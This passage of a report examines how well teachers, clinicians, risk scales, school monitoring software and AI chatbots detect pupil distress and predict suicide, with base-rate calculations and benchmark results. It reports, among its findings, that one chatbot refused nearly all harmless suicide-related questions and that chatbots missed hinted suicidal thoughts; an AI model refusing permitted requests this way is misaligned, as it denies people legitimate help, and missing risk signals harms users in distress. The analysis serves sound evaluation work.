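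The 56% from the British survey therefore doesn't apply to child abuse, where the evidence comes from what happens to teachers' reports. It also doesn't measure how well teachers recognise suicidal thoughts, because a pupil with no disorder could make Beth's remark, and one with severe ADHD may have no wish to die. If Beth writes that her father hits her, the tutor no longer has to recognise a subtle sign, but must still decide what to do about her disclosure.

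### What an AI tutor could borrow

Teachers in the Brazilian study had more trouble with the normal adolescent than with any of the disorders, which suggests that developers should include plenty of ordinary teenage complaints in a tutor's training examples and test whether the tutor leaves them alone. *Secondary School Teachers’ Disorder-Specific Mental Health Literacy*, a 2026 review, similarly warns that teachers who lack this literacy may both miss problems and read too much into normal life. Whether training people to notice distress reduces suicidal behaviour is a separate question.

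A structured form would suit software in some ways, because a software tutor can apply the same criteria to every pupil and isn't limited to two nominations. But the forms in these studies worked as well as they did because teachers who had watched the children for months filled them in. A tutor that had only seen Beth work through thirty algebra problems would have to leave most items blank. The Norwegian results also show that somebody has to choose a threshold, and that this choice can matter more than who observes the child.

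The most useful lesson for an AI assistant is probably to get a second opinion. In the British survey, 31% of pupils had a disorder when only the teacher was concerned, 33% when only the parent was, and 74% when both were. Cunningham (2011), in *Accuracy of Educator Nominations in Identifying Students*, also found that individual school mental health professionals were worse than their team as a whole at identifying pupils with symptoms of depression.

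The parent's opinion helps because the parent sees the child outside school. A company reviewer who rereads Beth's sentence may catch an obvious mistake by the software, but has no new information about her. A safeguarding lead who asks her form tutor whether she has seemed different lately gets a second opinion from someone who has seen her. Asking her parents could add more, unless one of them is the cause of her distress.

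The supplier has no equivalent of a teacher's months of face-to-face observation. It can compare Beth's typing and hours of use with her own past and with other pupils', which is a limited version of what a teacher does, but it can't see that she has started eating lunch alone. It also doesn't have the same chance to wait. One teacher in the English training study asked a boy whether they could talk about his home life, and he cried and said no. She didn't press him, and the following week he came to her and asked to talk.

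Text may still reveal the kind of distress that teachers are worst at noticing. The twelve Brazilian pupils whose anxiety or low mood had gone unnoticed in class reported it on a questionnaire. A pupil who would never approach a teacher might also type a sentence like Beth's.

That advantage has limits. The Brazilian pupils were answering direct questions from researchers, while an AI maths tutor sees only the maths and whatever else a pupil chooses to mention. Mathews and colleagues also cite earlier work in which young people's own answers predicted a diagnosis less well than their parents' or teachers' did. And a quiet pupil may be just as quiet with software, so the tutor would see only correct answers.

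## How well clinicians and algorithms judge danger

Clinicians are only fair at recognising depression, and neither they nor software can predict suicide well enough to say which person will die. Diagnosing depression means judging how a patient is now, which a careful interview can check, while deciding that a patient is likely to attempt suicide is a prediction that only later events can test. An alert about Beth could mean either that she seems very unhappy now or that she may try to kill herself.

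### Recognising depression

*Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (Mitchell et al., 2009) pooled studies that compared family doctors' (GPs') own judgement with researchers' interviews of the same patients. In the 19 studies that measured both missed cases and false alarms, GPs recognised depression in 50% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 81% of those who didn't. About 22% of the patients were depressed, so for every 100 patients, GPs found about 10 cases, missed about 10, and wrongly identified depression in another 15.

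British teachers were concerned about 41% of pupils with anxiety or depression, so medical training seems to add less than one might hope, although teachers have months with a pupil and GPs have only minutes with a patient. GPs were more accurate when they assessed patients over three to twelve months than in a single assessment, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest seeing possible cases again. A safeguarding lead can also see Beth more than once.

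Patients with depressive symptoms often don't bring up their mental health with their doctor. *Unrecognised depression among older people*, a study of Norwegian general practice, found that only 32% of patients with moderate symptoms talked about their mental health at the appointment. Their GPs already knew about the depression in 58% of these patients and suspected it in about another 10%. They were unaware of it in the rest, even though most patients with such symptoms saw their GP at least five times a year.

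Teenagers' depression is even less likely to appear in medical records. Researchers in south-west England assessed 3,084 people aged 17 or 18 and found that 243 were depressed. According to *Assessing and predicting adolescent and early adulthood common mental disorders*, GP records identified 4% of the 243 when the researchers counted only treated diagnoses, and 24% when they also counted symptoms or treatment alone. Some of these teenagers had probably never told a doctor, so the GPs aren't wholly to blame. But an algorithm trained on such records will learn to classify most depressed teenagers as not depressed.

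*Under detection of depression in primary care settings* (Fekadu, Demissie and colleagues, 2022) pooled four reports from low- and middle-income countries and found that clinicians detected only 7% of depression cases. The reports defined a case by a score on a short questionnaire, so some of the patients counted as missed may not have had depression. In the one study that checked, clinicians were more likely to detect depression when it was severe or the patient was suicidal.

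Looking harder for depression can also produce more false alarms. *Interventions to improve the detection of depression in primary healthcare* describes a programme of training and support at two practices. At one, sensitivity rose from 25% to 50% while specificity fell from 94% to 72%. At the other, sensitivity rose from 60% to 83% with almost no loss of specificity, but specificity was only 62% to begin with. In a trial reported in *Improving the precision of depression diagnosis in general practice*, GPs diagnosed depression that an interview didn't confirm in 7% of patients when they assessed them in the usual way and in 17% when they actively looked for cases.

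### Predicting who will self-harm again

People who have just been in hospital after harming themselves are much easier to make predictions about than the general public, because about one in six returns within a year. In *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, Woodford, Spittal and colleagues pooled eight evaluations covering 22,499 predictions that clinicians made, without using a scale, about such patients or patients in psychiatric hospitals.

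Of the patients who later harmed themselves, the clinicians had rated only 31% as high-risk. The other 69% may include patients rated "medium risk", because Woodford and colleagues generally merged that group with "low risk". The high-risk label was also a weak predictor, since only 22% of the patients given it harmed themselves again, compared with about 15% of all patients.

In one British study, mental health specialists' high-risk labels were no more accurate than those of emergency department staff. Emergency department staff labelled 20% of their patients high-risk, and 21% of those labels were correct. Mental health staff labelled about half as many, and 20% were correct. The one evaluation that counted medium-risk patients as high-risk had a sensitivity of 85%, but it flagged two-thirds of all episodes, and only 22% of the flags were correct.

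Woodford and colleagues doubt that successful treatment explains many of the false alarms. A prediction can look wrong because the clinician who labeled the patient high-risk also arranged therapy that prevented self-harm. But many patients never attend treatment, and the most effective therapy reduced repeat self-harm by only about 10 percentage points. Even if every high-risk patient had received that therapy and benefited as much, only about 32% of them would have self-harmed without it.

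Checklists of risk factors don't reliably identify which patients will die by suicide. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that combined risk factors such as past suicide attempts and depressed mood to pick out a high-risk group. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of the others. The risk factors are therefore informative, but most high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the suicides were in the lower-risk group. Predictions in the newer studies were no more accurate than in those from decades earlier.

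A checklist can look impressive only because its threshold is low enough to flag most patients. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* (Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues, 2018) applied four scales to 4,000 visits to English hospitals after self-harm. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule flagged 98% of the visits that were followed by another within six months, but it flagged 89% of all visits. It also flagged 16 of the 18 visits that were followed by suicide, which is also 89%, so the flag did not distinguish the patients who would die by suicide from the rest.

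Clinicians and patients predicted repeat self-harm better than a scale that combined risk factors. Taylor, Steeg and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items*, used data from five English hospitals where clinicians and patients had each rated, from 1 to 10, how likely the patient was to self-harm again within six months. Given one patient who self-harmed again and one who didn't, the clinicians' ratings would rate the first as more likely to do so 74% of the time, and the patients' own ratings 71%. No single item from the scales did better than 65%, and a new scale built from the best items reached 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

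The patients in Taylor's study were adults who had agreed to take part, so a thirteen-year-old who doesn't know who is reading may be less candid. Still, the result is evidence against guessing Beth's intentions from her wording when someone could ask her.

### Algorithms that read health records

Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following a fixed checklist, raised hopes of more accurate prediction. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records, mostly from hospitals, insurers and national registers. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and the type of study, and specificity ranged from 91% to 95%.

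The 82% figure probably overstates how well the algorithms would work in practice, because it comes from case-control studies, which compare selected people who have self-harmed with others who haven't. Cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients over time, are closer to how a hospital would use an algorithm. In those studies, sensitivity was 46% for self-harm and 45% for suicide, so the algorithms missed more than half of the cases. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and concluded that the algorithms were no better than the older scales.

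*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (Pontén, Flygare and colleagues, 2024) was a small study of Swedish patients aged 13 to 17 who were about to start online therapy for self-injury without suicidal intent. Clinicians used their "clinical hunch" to predict which patients would have stopped injuring themselves a month after treatment, and were right 63% of the time. An algorithm with the same information was right 67% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial excluded anyone at immediate risk of suicide, so its results don't show whether clinicians or software would be better at spotting a teenager at such risk.

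### Why most warnings about rare events are wrong

In the earlier example of 1,000 pupils, most flags were wrong because so few pupils had suicidal thoughts. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the exact share of flags that are wrong for any base rate.

Suppose software watches a large group. The true cases it flags, as a share of the whole group, are the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. The false alarms are everyone else, which is 1 minus the base rate, multiplied by the share of them that the software wrongly flags, which is 1 minus the specificity. The positive predictive value is the true cases divided by all the flags:

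**Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]**

Spittal and colleagues assume that 0.01% of the general population, or 100 people in a million, die by suicide each year. An algorithm with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, slightly better than the average for suicide in their cohort studies, would flag 50 of those 100 people. It would also flag 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 people. Only 50 of its 50,045 flags, or 0.1%, would be right.

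A quicker way to do the same calculation is to divide the sensitivity by the share of non-cases flagged. This gives the likelihood ratio, here 50% ÷ 5% = 10. A flag multiplies a person's odds of the outcome by that number, so odds of 1 to 9,999 become 10 to 9,999, or about one in a thousand. In groups where the outcome is more common, a much larger share of the same algorithm's flags are correct.

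| What the algorithm predicts over a year | Base rate | Share of flags that are right | False alarms for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | About 20 |
| Self-harm in the general population | 1.5% | 13.2% | About 7 |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% | About 5 |
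| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% | About 1.4 |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | About 0.5 |

The first three columns come from Spittal and colleagues, and the last is derived from those three. Spittal and colleagues also explain how a published algorithm can look far more accurate than it would be in use. In one American study in their review, the researchers selected 342 patients so that about half had self-harmed, and 86% of the algorithm's flags were right. If only 2.1% of patients had self-harmed, as in the cohort studies, about 12% of the flags would have been right.

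Better software would help, but less than people expect, because suicide is rare in the general population. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) quotes an example from Bryan's book *Rethinking Suicide* of a hypothetical test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group where 20% of people die by suicide, 96% of the test's warnings would be correct. If it were used on everyone in the United States, where the suicide rate was 13 per 100,000, only 1.3% of its warnings would be correct.

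Suicide is rare even among people who openly disclose suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues also describe a study that asked more than 80,000 people how often they had thoughts of being dead or hurting themselves, then followed them for four years. Among those who answered "almost every day", about 10 in 3,000 died by suicide, ten times the rate among people who reported no such thoughts. These people were plainly suffering and many needed help, but a warning that any given one of them would die by suicide would have been wrong about 99.7% of the time.

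To estimate Beth's risk with Bayes' rule, the school would need to know what share of thirteen-year-olds attempt suicide over the period it cares about, and how much more likely those pupils are than others to write that nobody would notice if they were gone. Without both numbers, a percentage beside her name on the safeguarding lead's screen would be a guess.

### Tonight is harder to predict than this year

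Clinicians often have to decide whether someone is safe to go home tonight. Teismann and colleagues show that death is usually harder to predict over such a short period than over a longer one, because fewer people die in a day than in a year.

They modelled the effect for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, using published suicide rates and the sensitivity (56%) and specificity (79%) that Large and colleagues had found. The results, including the false alarms, were calculated rather than observed.

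| Period after leaving hospital | Base rate of suicide | False alarms for each correct prediction (modelled) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48% | About 77 |
| 3 months | 0.28% | About 135 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | About 220 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | About 660 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | About 4,600 |

The bottom row is the least reliable. No study had measured the suicide rate for a single day, so Teismann and colleagues derived it from the rate for the first week. They also assumed that a method is as accurate over a day as it is over several years, although Large and colleagues found no studies with outcomes in under a month. Because the model covers only one day, it counts a patient who dies a few days later as a false alarm.

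A sign that appears only when someone is close to acting could predict suicide much better than these scales do. To produce only ten false alarms for each correct prediction over a day, it would have to be about 1,250 times as common among patients who die that day as among the rest. A mention of feeling low can't come close to that ratio. A statement that someone will kill themselves tonight, with a plan and the means, is a far stronger sign, though these studies don't measure how strong.

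The problem matters for AI companies because OpenAI and Meta would contact the authorities about a suicidal chatbot user only when the danger is imminent, and perhaps not even then. The rule sensibly keeps the police away from people who are merely sad, but it requires reviewers to make the kind of prediction that is hardest to get right, about someone they have never met.

Even software that judged every conversation perfectly would miss some suicides, because it can't flag what people don't write. According to Teismann and colleagues, about 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't tell anyone. Suicidal thoughts can also rise and fall quickly, so a judgement may be out of date within hours. In studies of suicide attempts, between 11% and 17% of people said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

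### Why NICE tells clinicians not to grade the risk

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance on health and social care in England. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells clinicians not to sort people into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or further self-harm. It tells them not to use those grades, or risk scales, to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. The guideline is also meant for staff in educational settings.

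The main reason is that the grades are too inaccurate for the decisions clinicians base on them. Patients labelled "low risk" may get little or no follow-up, yet a large share of the people who die by suicide come from that group. Patients labelled "high risk" may lose some freedom of movement or have to wait for trauma treatment. Teismann and colleagues point out that about 95% of the people who face these restrictions and delays will never die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues add that a focus on grading can falsely reassure staff and distract them from basic care, such as seeing people promptly after self-harm.

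NICE still wants clinicians to ask about suicide. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that the guideline directs them to focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe, and newer NHS England guidance takes the same approach. Critics say the evidence review behind NICE's advice on risk tools had serious limitations. The advice seems sound to me for prediction, given the larger reviews by Woodford, Large and Spittal, but those reviews provide less evidence on whether structured questions help a junior doctor remember what to ask.

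Spittal and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force doesn't recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care, while the Joint Commission recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians can ask this and still refuse to predict who will die, because the question is about what the patient is thinking now.

A company that put a red, amber or green suicide rating beside each pupil's name would be doing roughly what NICE tells clinicians not to do. The green rating would be the most worrying, because a busy safeguarding lead could easily take it to mean that a pupil was safe.

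### What a flag can still be good for

Defenders of risk models reply that a health service with limited staff can use the scores to decide whom to help first, even if they can't predict exactly who will die. In one American study of mental health patients, the 5% with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A clinic that could telephone only one patient in twenty would reach far more of the people who go on to attempt suicide by calling those with the highest scores than by choosing at random.

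Spittal and colleagues answer that more than half of the deaths would still occur among the other 95%, and that most of the intensive care would go to people who didn't need it. In that study, only about one in 330 flags for suicide was right. They accept that cheaper help might be worth it. In a simulation they cite, a programme of active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective even if the test for choosing patients had a sensitivity of just 17%, with a specificity of 95%.

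Both sides have a point, and much depends on what happens to the patients who aren't flagged. A friendly phone call to 330 patients is worth the money if it helps even a few of them, and most will not mind. Taking appointments away from everyone else to make those calls possible is much harder to defend. Large and colleagues make the related objection that sorting patients is useful only if there is some treatment that high-risk patients should have and the others shouldn't. Teismann and colleagues, who firmly oppose predicting individual suicides, allow that models might help health systems find groups that need more support.

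The other reply is that an alert needn't be a prediction. If the alert about Beth means "this pupil seems distressed and someone should talk to her", it is right if she is distressed, whatever she does later. Distress is also far more common than suicide, so alerts about it are more likely to be right. GPs were right about 42% of the patients they thought were depressed, and about half of the pupils who concerned British teachers had a disorder. Those figures are modest but far higher than 0.1%, and a mistaken alert may lead only to a slightly awkward conversation.

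This defence works only for actions that present distress would justify by itself. A form tutor can take Beth aside because she seems miserable. Sending the police to a child's house at midnight is justified only if she might otherwise be dead by morning, so that decision still depends on prediction. One alternative to grading risk is to judge patients by the severity of their current suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues concede that severity alone is weak grounds for forcing patients into hospital, because most people whom clinicians assess as severely suicidal will not die soon. A company that calls emergency services when a user says they will die tonight may well be right, but it should expect many of those calls, and quite possibly most, to be about people who would have lived anyway.

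## How well school monitoring software and chatbots detect distress

School monitoring software raises many false alarms, and nobody knows how many pupils in distress it misses. Chatbots recognise explicit statements about suicide well but are less reliable with hints such as Beth's remark.

### From word lists to whole conversations

The simplest software checks what a pupil reads or types against a list of words. It would probably miss Beth's remark that nobody would notice if she were gone, because none of those words is alarming on its own. A text classifier, which learns from thousands of labelled examples, might flag the remark because it estimates how closely a message resembles earlier ones about suicide or self-harm. A large language model can process the whole conversation, including the fact that she had just got an equation wrong. Software can also look for patterns across an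 account, such as several bleak remarks in a month.

Companies often combine these methods, and some then have an employee check the result. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies that sell monitoring to American schools. On their websites, 10 reported using AI and 12 reported monitoring pupils around the clock, but only 6 reported having a human review team.

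Gaggle, one of the largest school monitoring companies, monitors about six million pupils. Bryan and Lurye (2025) describe how it works in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. An algorithm scans what pupils write and search for on school devices and accounts, and sends a screenshot of anything worrying to a Gaggle employee. If the employee thinks it might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. When the danger seems imminent, Gaggle calls school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the pupil.

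### Homework, stories and song titles

Software that relies on word lists makes the most obvious mistakes. In *GoGuardian*, Maass, Barnett and Kelley examined records from school districts that used the monitoring company of that name. They worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that opposes such monitoring. One GoGuardian product flagged any web page that contained a listed word, even if the word was only in a reader's comment or in hidden code. In one Texas district, the word "colon" set off more than 900 flags in two months, some on pages about punctuation. The list also included Spanish slang, so the product flagged restaurant menus until GoGuardian removed the foreign words.

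In a California district of about 4,400 pupils, the same product flagged 9,387 page visits in six days. The only direct reference to suicide that Maass and colleagues found among them was the title of a rap song. The product screens mainly for sexual and other unsuitable material, so this is better evidence against word lists than against software built to detect distress.

Beacon, GoGuardian's separate classifier for suicide and self-harm, did better. In one Florida district, most of its two dozen or so alerts followed searches that were plainly about suicide. But it also reported that a pupil looking up a crossword answer was actively planning suicide. Another pupil, apparently expecting an alert, had typed into the search box that they were not suicidal. In a Texas district, Beacon's only alert came from a search that led mostly to video games.

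Even a good classifier can misjudge fiction, because a character's despair may read like a pupil's. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged a short story with a mildly violent scene, an essay about consent and a silly chat between friends. A reviewer who sees only a screenshot may not know that a teacher assigned the essay.

Software that monitors phones also has to deal with slang and other people's messages. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed American parents who had received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that deliberately sends alerts on weak evidence. The researchers tried to include only parents whom the alert had worried, but 73 of the 290 who completed most of the survey said they had no concern after reading it. Of the 217 who were concerned, 69 first learned from the alert that their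 child might be at risk. The app can therefore tell some parents something important and bother others for nothing, but this survey can't show how often either happens.

### What schools found when they checked the alerts

The clearest false alarm figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, because reporters obtained the school district's records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Gaggle flagged one pupil for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

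Only a little over a third of the alerts therefore concerned something that officials thought mattered, even though a person at Gaggle checks alerts before the school receives them. That share isn't the positive predictive value for distress, because Gaggle also looks for violence, bullying and nudity. For example, it reported a photography class to the principal for supposed nudity, and pupils proved it wrong with copies of the pictures. Officials may also dismiss an alert about a pupil who really is unhappy.

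Pupils who sued the district make the more serious allegation that Gaggle often intercepted pupils' messages asking for help before they reached the teacher, counsellor or parent, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. If that is true, the software sometimes hindered pupils who were already seeking help.

The Lawrence school district let its contract with Gaggle end in summer 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025) reports that the district replaced it with ManagedMethods, a seemingly similar monitoring tool. The Gaggle figures may not apply to the new tool, which could raise more or fewer false alarms.

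Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, about 10% of the district, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. Pupils there may have been more troubled than others, but they probably also wrote more stories and poems. Across the district, Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence.

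Officials in both districts defend the alerts. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor who receives three or four alerts a month said families often don't know their child is struggling, and another valued even the milder alerts because they let her meet pupils she might not otherwise have met. They have a point, since a district can receive hundreds of useless alerts and still find a pupil who is about to attempt suicide. But some alerts have led to arrests or involuntary psychiatric examinations, so a mistaken alert can do much more harm than an awkward talk with a counsellor.

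### Nobody counts the pupils whom the software misses

Lawrence's records cover only flagged pupils, the first row in the table of 100 invented pupils near the start of this report. They show how many alerts officials thought were right, but not how many pupils were in distress and never set off an alert. Without that number, neither critics nor schools can tell whether the software misses most pupils in distress or catches them.

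In a national survey, 18.8% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide, which would be about 188 students in a typical school of 1,000. If software flagged 10% of that school, as Gaggle did across Vancouver, it would flag 100 students. Even if all 100 had considered suicide, the software would have missed about 88 others. Many alerts are wrong or about something else, so it would probably miss far more.

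*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the monitoring company Bark, compared 227 pupils who had set off a severe suicide or self-harm alert with 1,135 others at the same schools who had not. Bark sorts worrying content into categories such as bullying, depression and violence. Compared with pupils who had no earlier alerts, those with earlier alerts in at least five of eight categories had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert.

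The study gives a strong reason to look at patterns across an account instead of single messages. But it used Bark's alert as its measure of suicidal behaviour, so it would not count a pupil who attempted suicide without writing anything alarming on a school account. Reviewers confirmed that the severe alerts were valid, which guards against false alarms but not missed cases. The study also reports that severe alerts were more than 95% accurate but does not define accuracy. If it means the share of all messages classified correctly, software that never flagged anything could score higher, because nearly all messages are harmless.

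Newer figures from the companies still don't show how often the software is right. GoGuardian's *Proactive AI Detection for Student Well-being*, a marketing sheet, reports more than 122,000 alerts for "active planning" in 2025, of which more than 7,000 were escalated. The rest can't be counted as false alarms, because an alert that wasn't escalated may still have been correct. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF points out that the company devised the measure itself and keeps the workings of its software secret. Lurye found that companies closely guard their false alarm rates, so outsiders usually learn them only when a school keeps its own records.

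### AI tutors that alert staff

Some AI tutors now send alerts themselves. Because pupils write to them directly, these tutors don't have to distinguish between an essay, a diary and a message to a friend, as Gaggle does, although a pupil may still be joking or asking for help with a story.

Kira Learning's *AI Companion* describes an assistant for schoolwork, despite its name. If a pupil mentions someone hurting them, a plan to hurt someone else or an intention to hurt themselves, the class teacher receives the pupil's name and what they said. Beth's message about her father would clearly trigger an alert, but her first remark might not, since she stated no intention. SchoolAI's *Student safety* describes a system in which each district chooses who receives alerts and teachers can read every conversation. A teacher who reads the messages around an alert can correct some of the software's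 mistakes, but the pupil loses considerable privacy.

According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for schools, first tells a pupil that it is concerned they are at risk of serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says yes and confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks standard questions about severity, gives a crisis line, helps write a safety plan and alerts school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

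This is a sensible way to deal with an ambiguous remark like Beth's, and the clinician's check stops a frightened pupil from cancelling the alert just by denying it. But a pupil who denies being in danger and intends to act that night may get no help until the next day.

### One company checked the conversations it hadn't flagged

Estimating how many cases software misses requires reading conversations that it didn't flag. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model that reads whole conversations had flagged all six, along with five others.

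The language model's sensitivity was therefore 100% and its specificity 99.2%, and 55% of its flags were correct. With only six true cases, the sensitivity is very uncertain, and the researchers' margin of error runs from 54% to 100%. The language model was a tool for auditing past conversations, while Ash's live warning system is a separate classifier that performed worse.

The researchers ran the language model over 20,000 conversations, and it flagged 800. The live classifier had also flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the true cases in this group, the share if all 456 were true cases. Ash had given the user crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. The other three were about self-harm.

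One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't trigger because the messages contained nothing explicit. No prewritten list of words could have included that code, but a system that retained the user's explanation could interpret it.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

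In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures are based on OpenAI's classification of what people type, so they leave out anyone who is suicidal but doesn't mention it, and they may include some people who are writing fiction.

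Suppose software as accurate as Ash's auditing model monitored 100,000 people, 150 of whom (0.15%) had written something suicidal. It would flag all 150, along with about 840 people who hadn't. Only 15% of its flags would be right, compared with 55% on Ash, where suicidal thoughts and self-harm were more common. Anyone who counted the flags would think the problem was more than six times as common as it was. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it doesn't give the false alarm rate or the share it catches.

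OpenAI publishes scores for how well its models respond to users in distress. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grader rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports that the score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on a test of replies to users who express an intention to harm themselves.

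OpenAI chose these conversations because its models had handled them badly, so ordinary users should get bad replies less often than the scores suggest. The scores also don't directly measure detection, which alerts depend on. A model can give a kind and harmless answer without detecting that the user is in danger. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

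### Models differ most in the middle

Varadarajan and colleagues summarise earlier research in which chatbots responded to questions about suicide much as experts would when the risk was very low or very high, but not when it was in between. Stamatis and colleagues repeated that test with newer models, measuring how often each chatbot directly answered 30 questions that clinicians had sorted by how dangerous a direct answer could be.

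| Risk, as clinicians rated it | Three GPT-5 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 53% | 5% |
| Low | 89–93% | 65% | 27% |
| Medium | 62–69% | 13% | 18% |
| High | 34–79% | 0% | 0% |
| Very high | 0–14% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT-5 models answered all of the safest questions and very few of the most dangerous ones. They differed most on the high-risk questions, which GPT-5.1 answered directly 79% of the time and GPT-5 34% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and Ash were more cautious, but Ash also declined to answer nearly all of the harmless questions, so it would not help a pupil writing an essay on suicide prevention. The test measures whether a chatbot can tell a dangerous question from a safe one, so it doesn't cover a case like Beth's, in which she didn't ask a question.

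Clinicians also disagree about how severe intermediate cases are. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. When two of them rated the same conversation, they chose the same level of suicide risk 65.7% of the time, and they agreed on the questions about identifying suicide risk 81.7% of the time. An AI model's severity rating may therefore match one clinician's rating even when it differs from another's.

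K-Bench tested 33 models in 125 configurations on the same 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement, but only 79.9 on exploring risk, which means finding out what lies behind a worrying remark. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Averaged over all the configurations, the models did worst on domestic violence.

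Other researchers found the same weakness in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a test with simulated users. An AI grader rated how well chatbots confirmed a possible risk. In half of its 90 ratings, it judged the chatbot's response potentially very harmful because the chatbot had not checked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment. If such a chatbot sent an alert to the safeguarding lead, it would not yet have asked the user the most important question.

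### Hints and long conversations

Chatbots do best when users say plainly what is wrong. In Nepal's audit, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the chatbots nearly always recommended outside help immediately.

In *TherapyProbe* (2026), three chatbots that had passed tests with direct statements all failed to respond properly when simulated users hinted at suicidal thoughts over several turns. The researchers found the same failure in all six models they used to check the result. Their method searches for conversations that go wrong, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

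Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, worked with 43 therapists and trainees to assess one open model, OLMo-2-32b. The more signs of risk a user gave, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend. Judd suspects that other models do the same, but a study of one model can't establish that, and several newer chatbots in Nepal's audit kept asking about the user's safety.

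In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it announced that further training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't publish the starting score, so the improvement could be, for example, from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The safety summaries that carry warnings from one ChatGPT conversation to the next may contain mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as a sign of danger days later, though OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

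### What expert labels can show about real users

A test like K-Bench is good for comparing models because it uses the same patients and grader for every model. A school choosing between two AI tutors could learn which underlying model asks better questions about a worrying remark. The test can also show whether a new version of a model is worse than the previous one.

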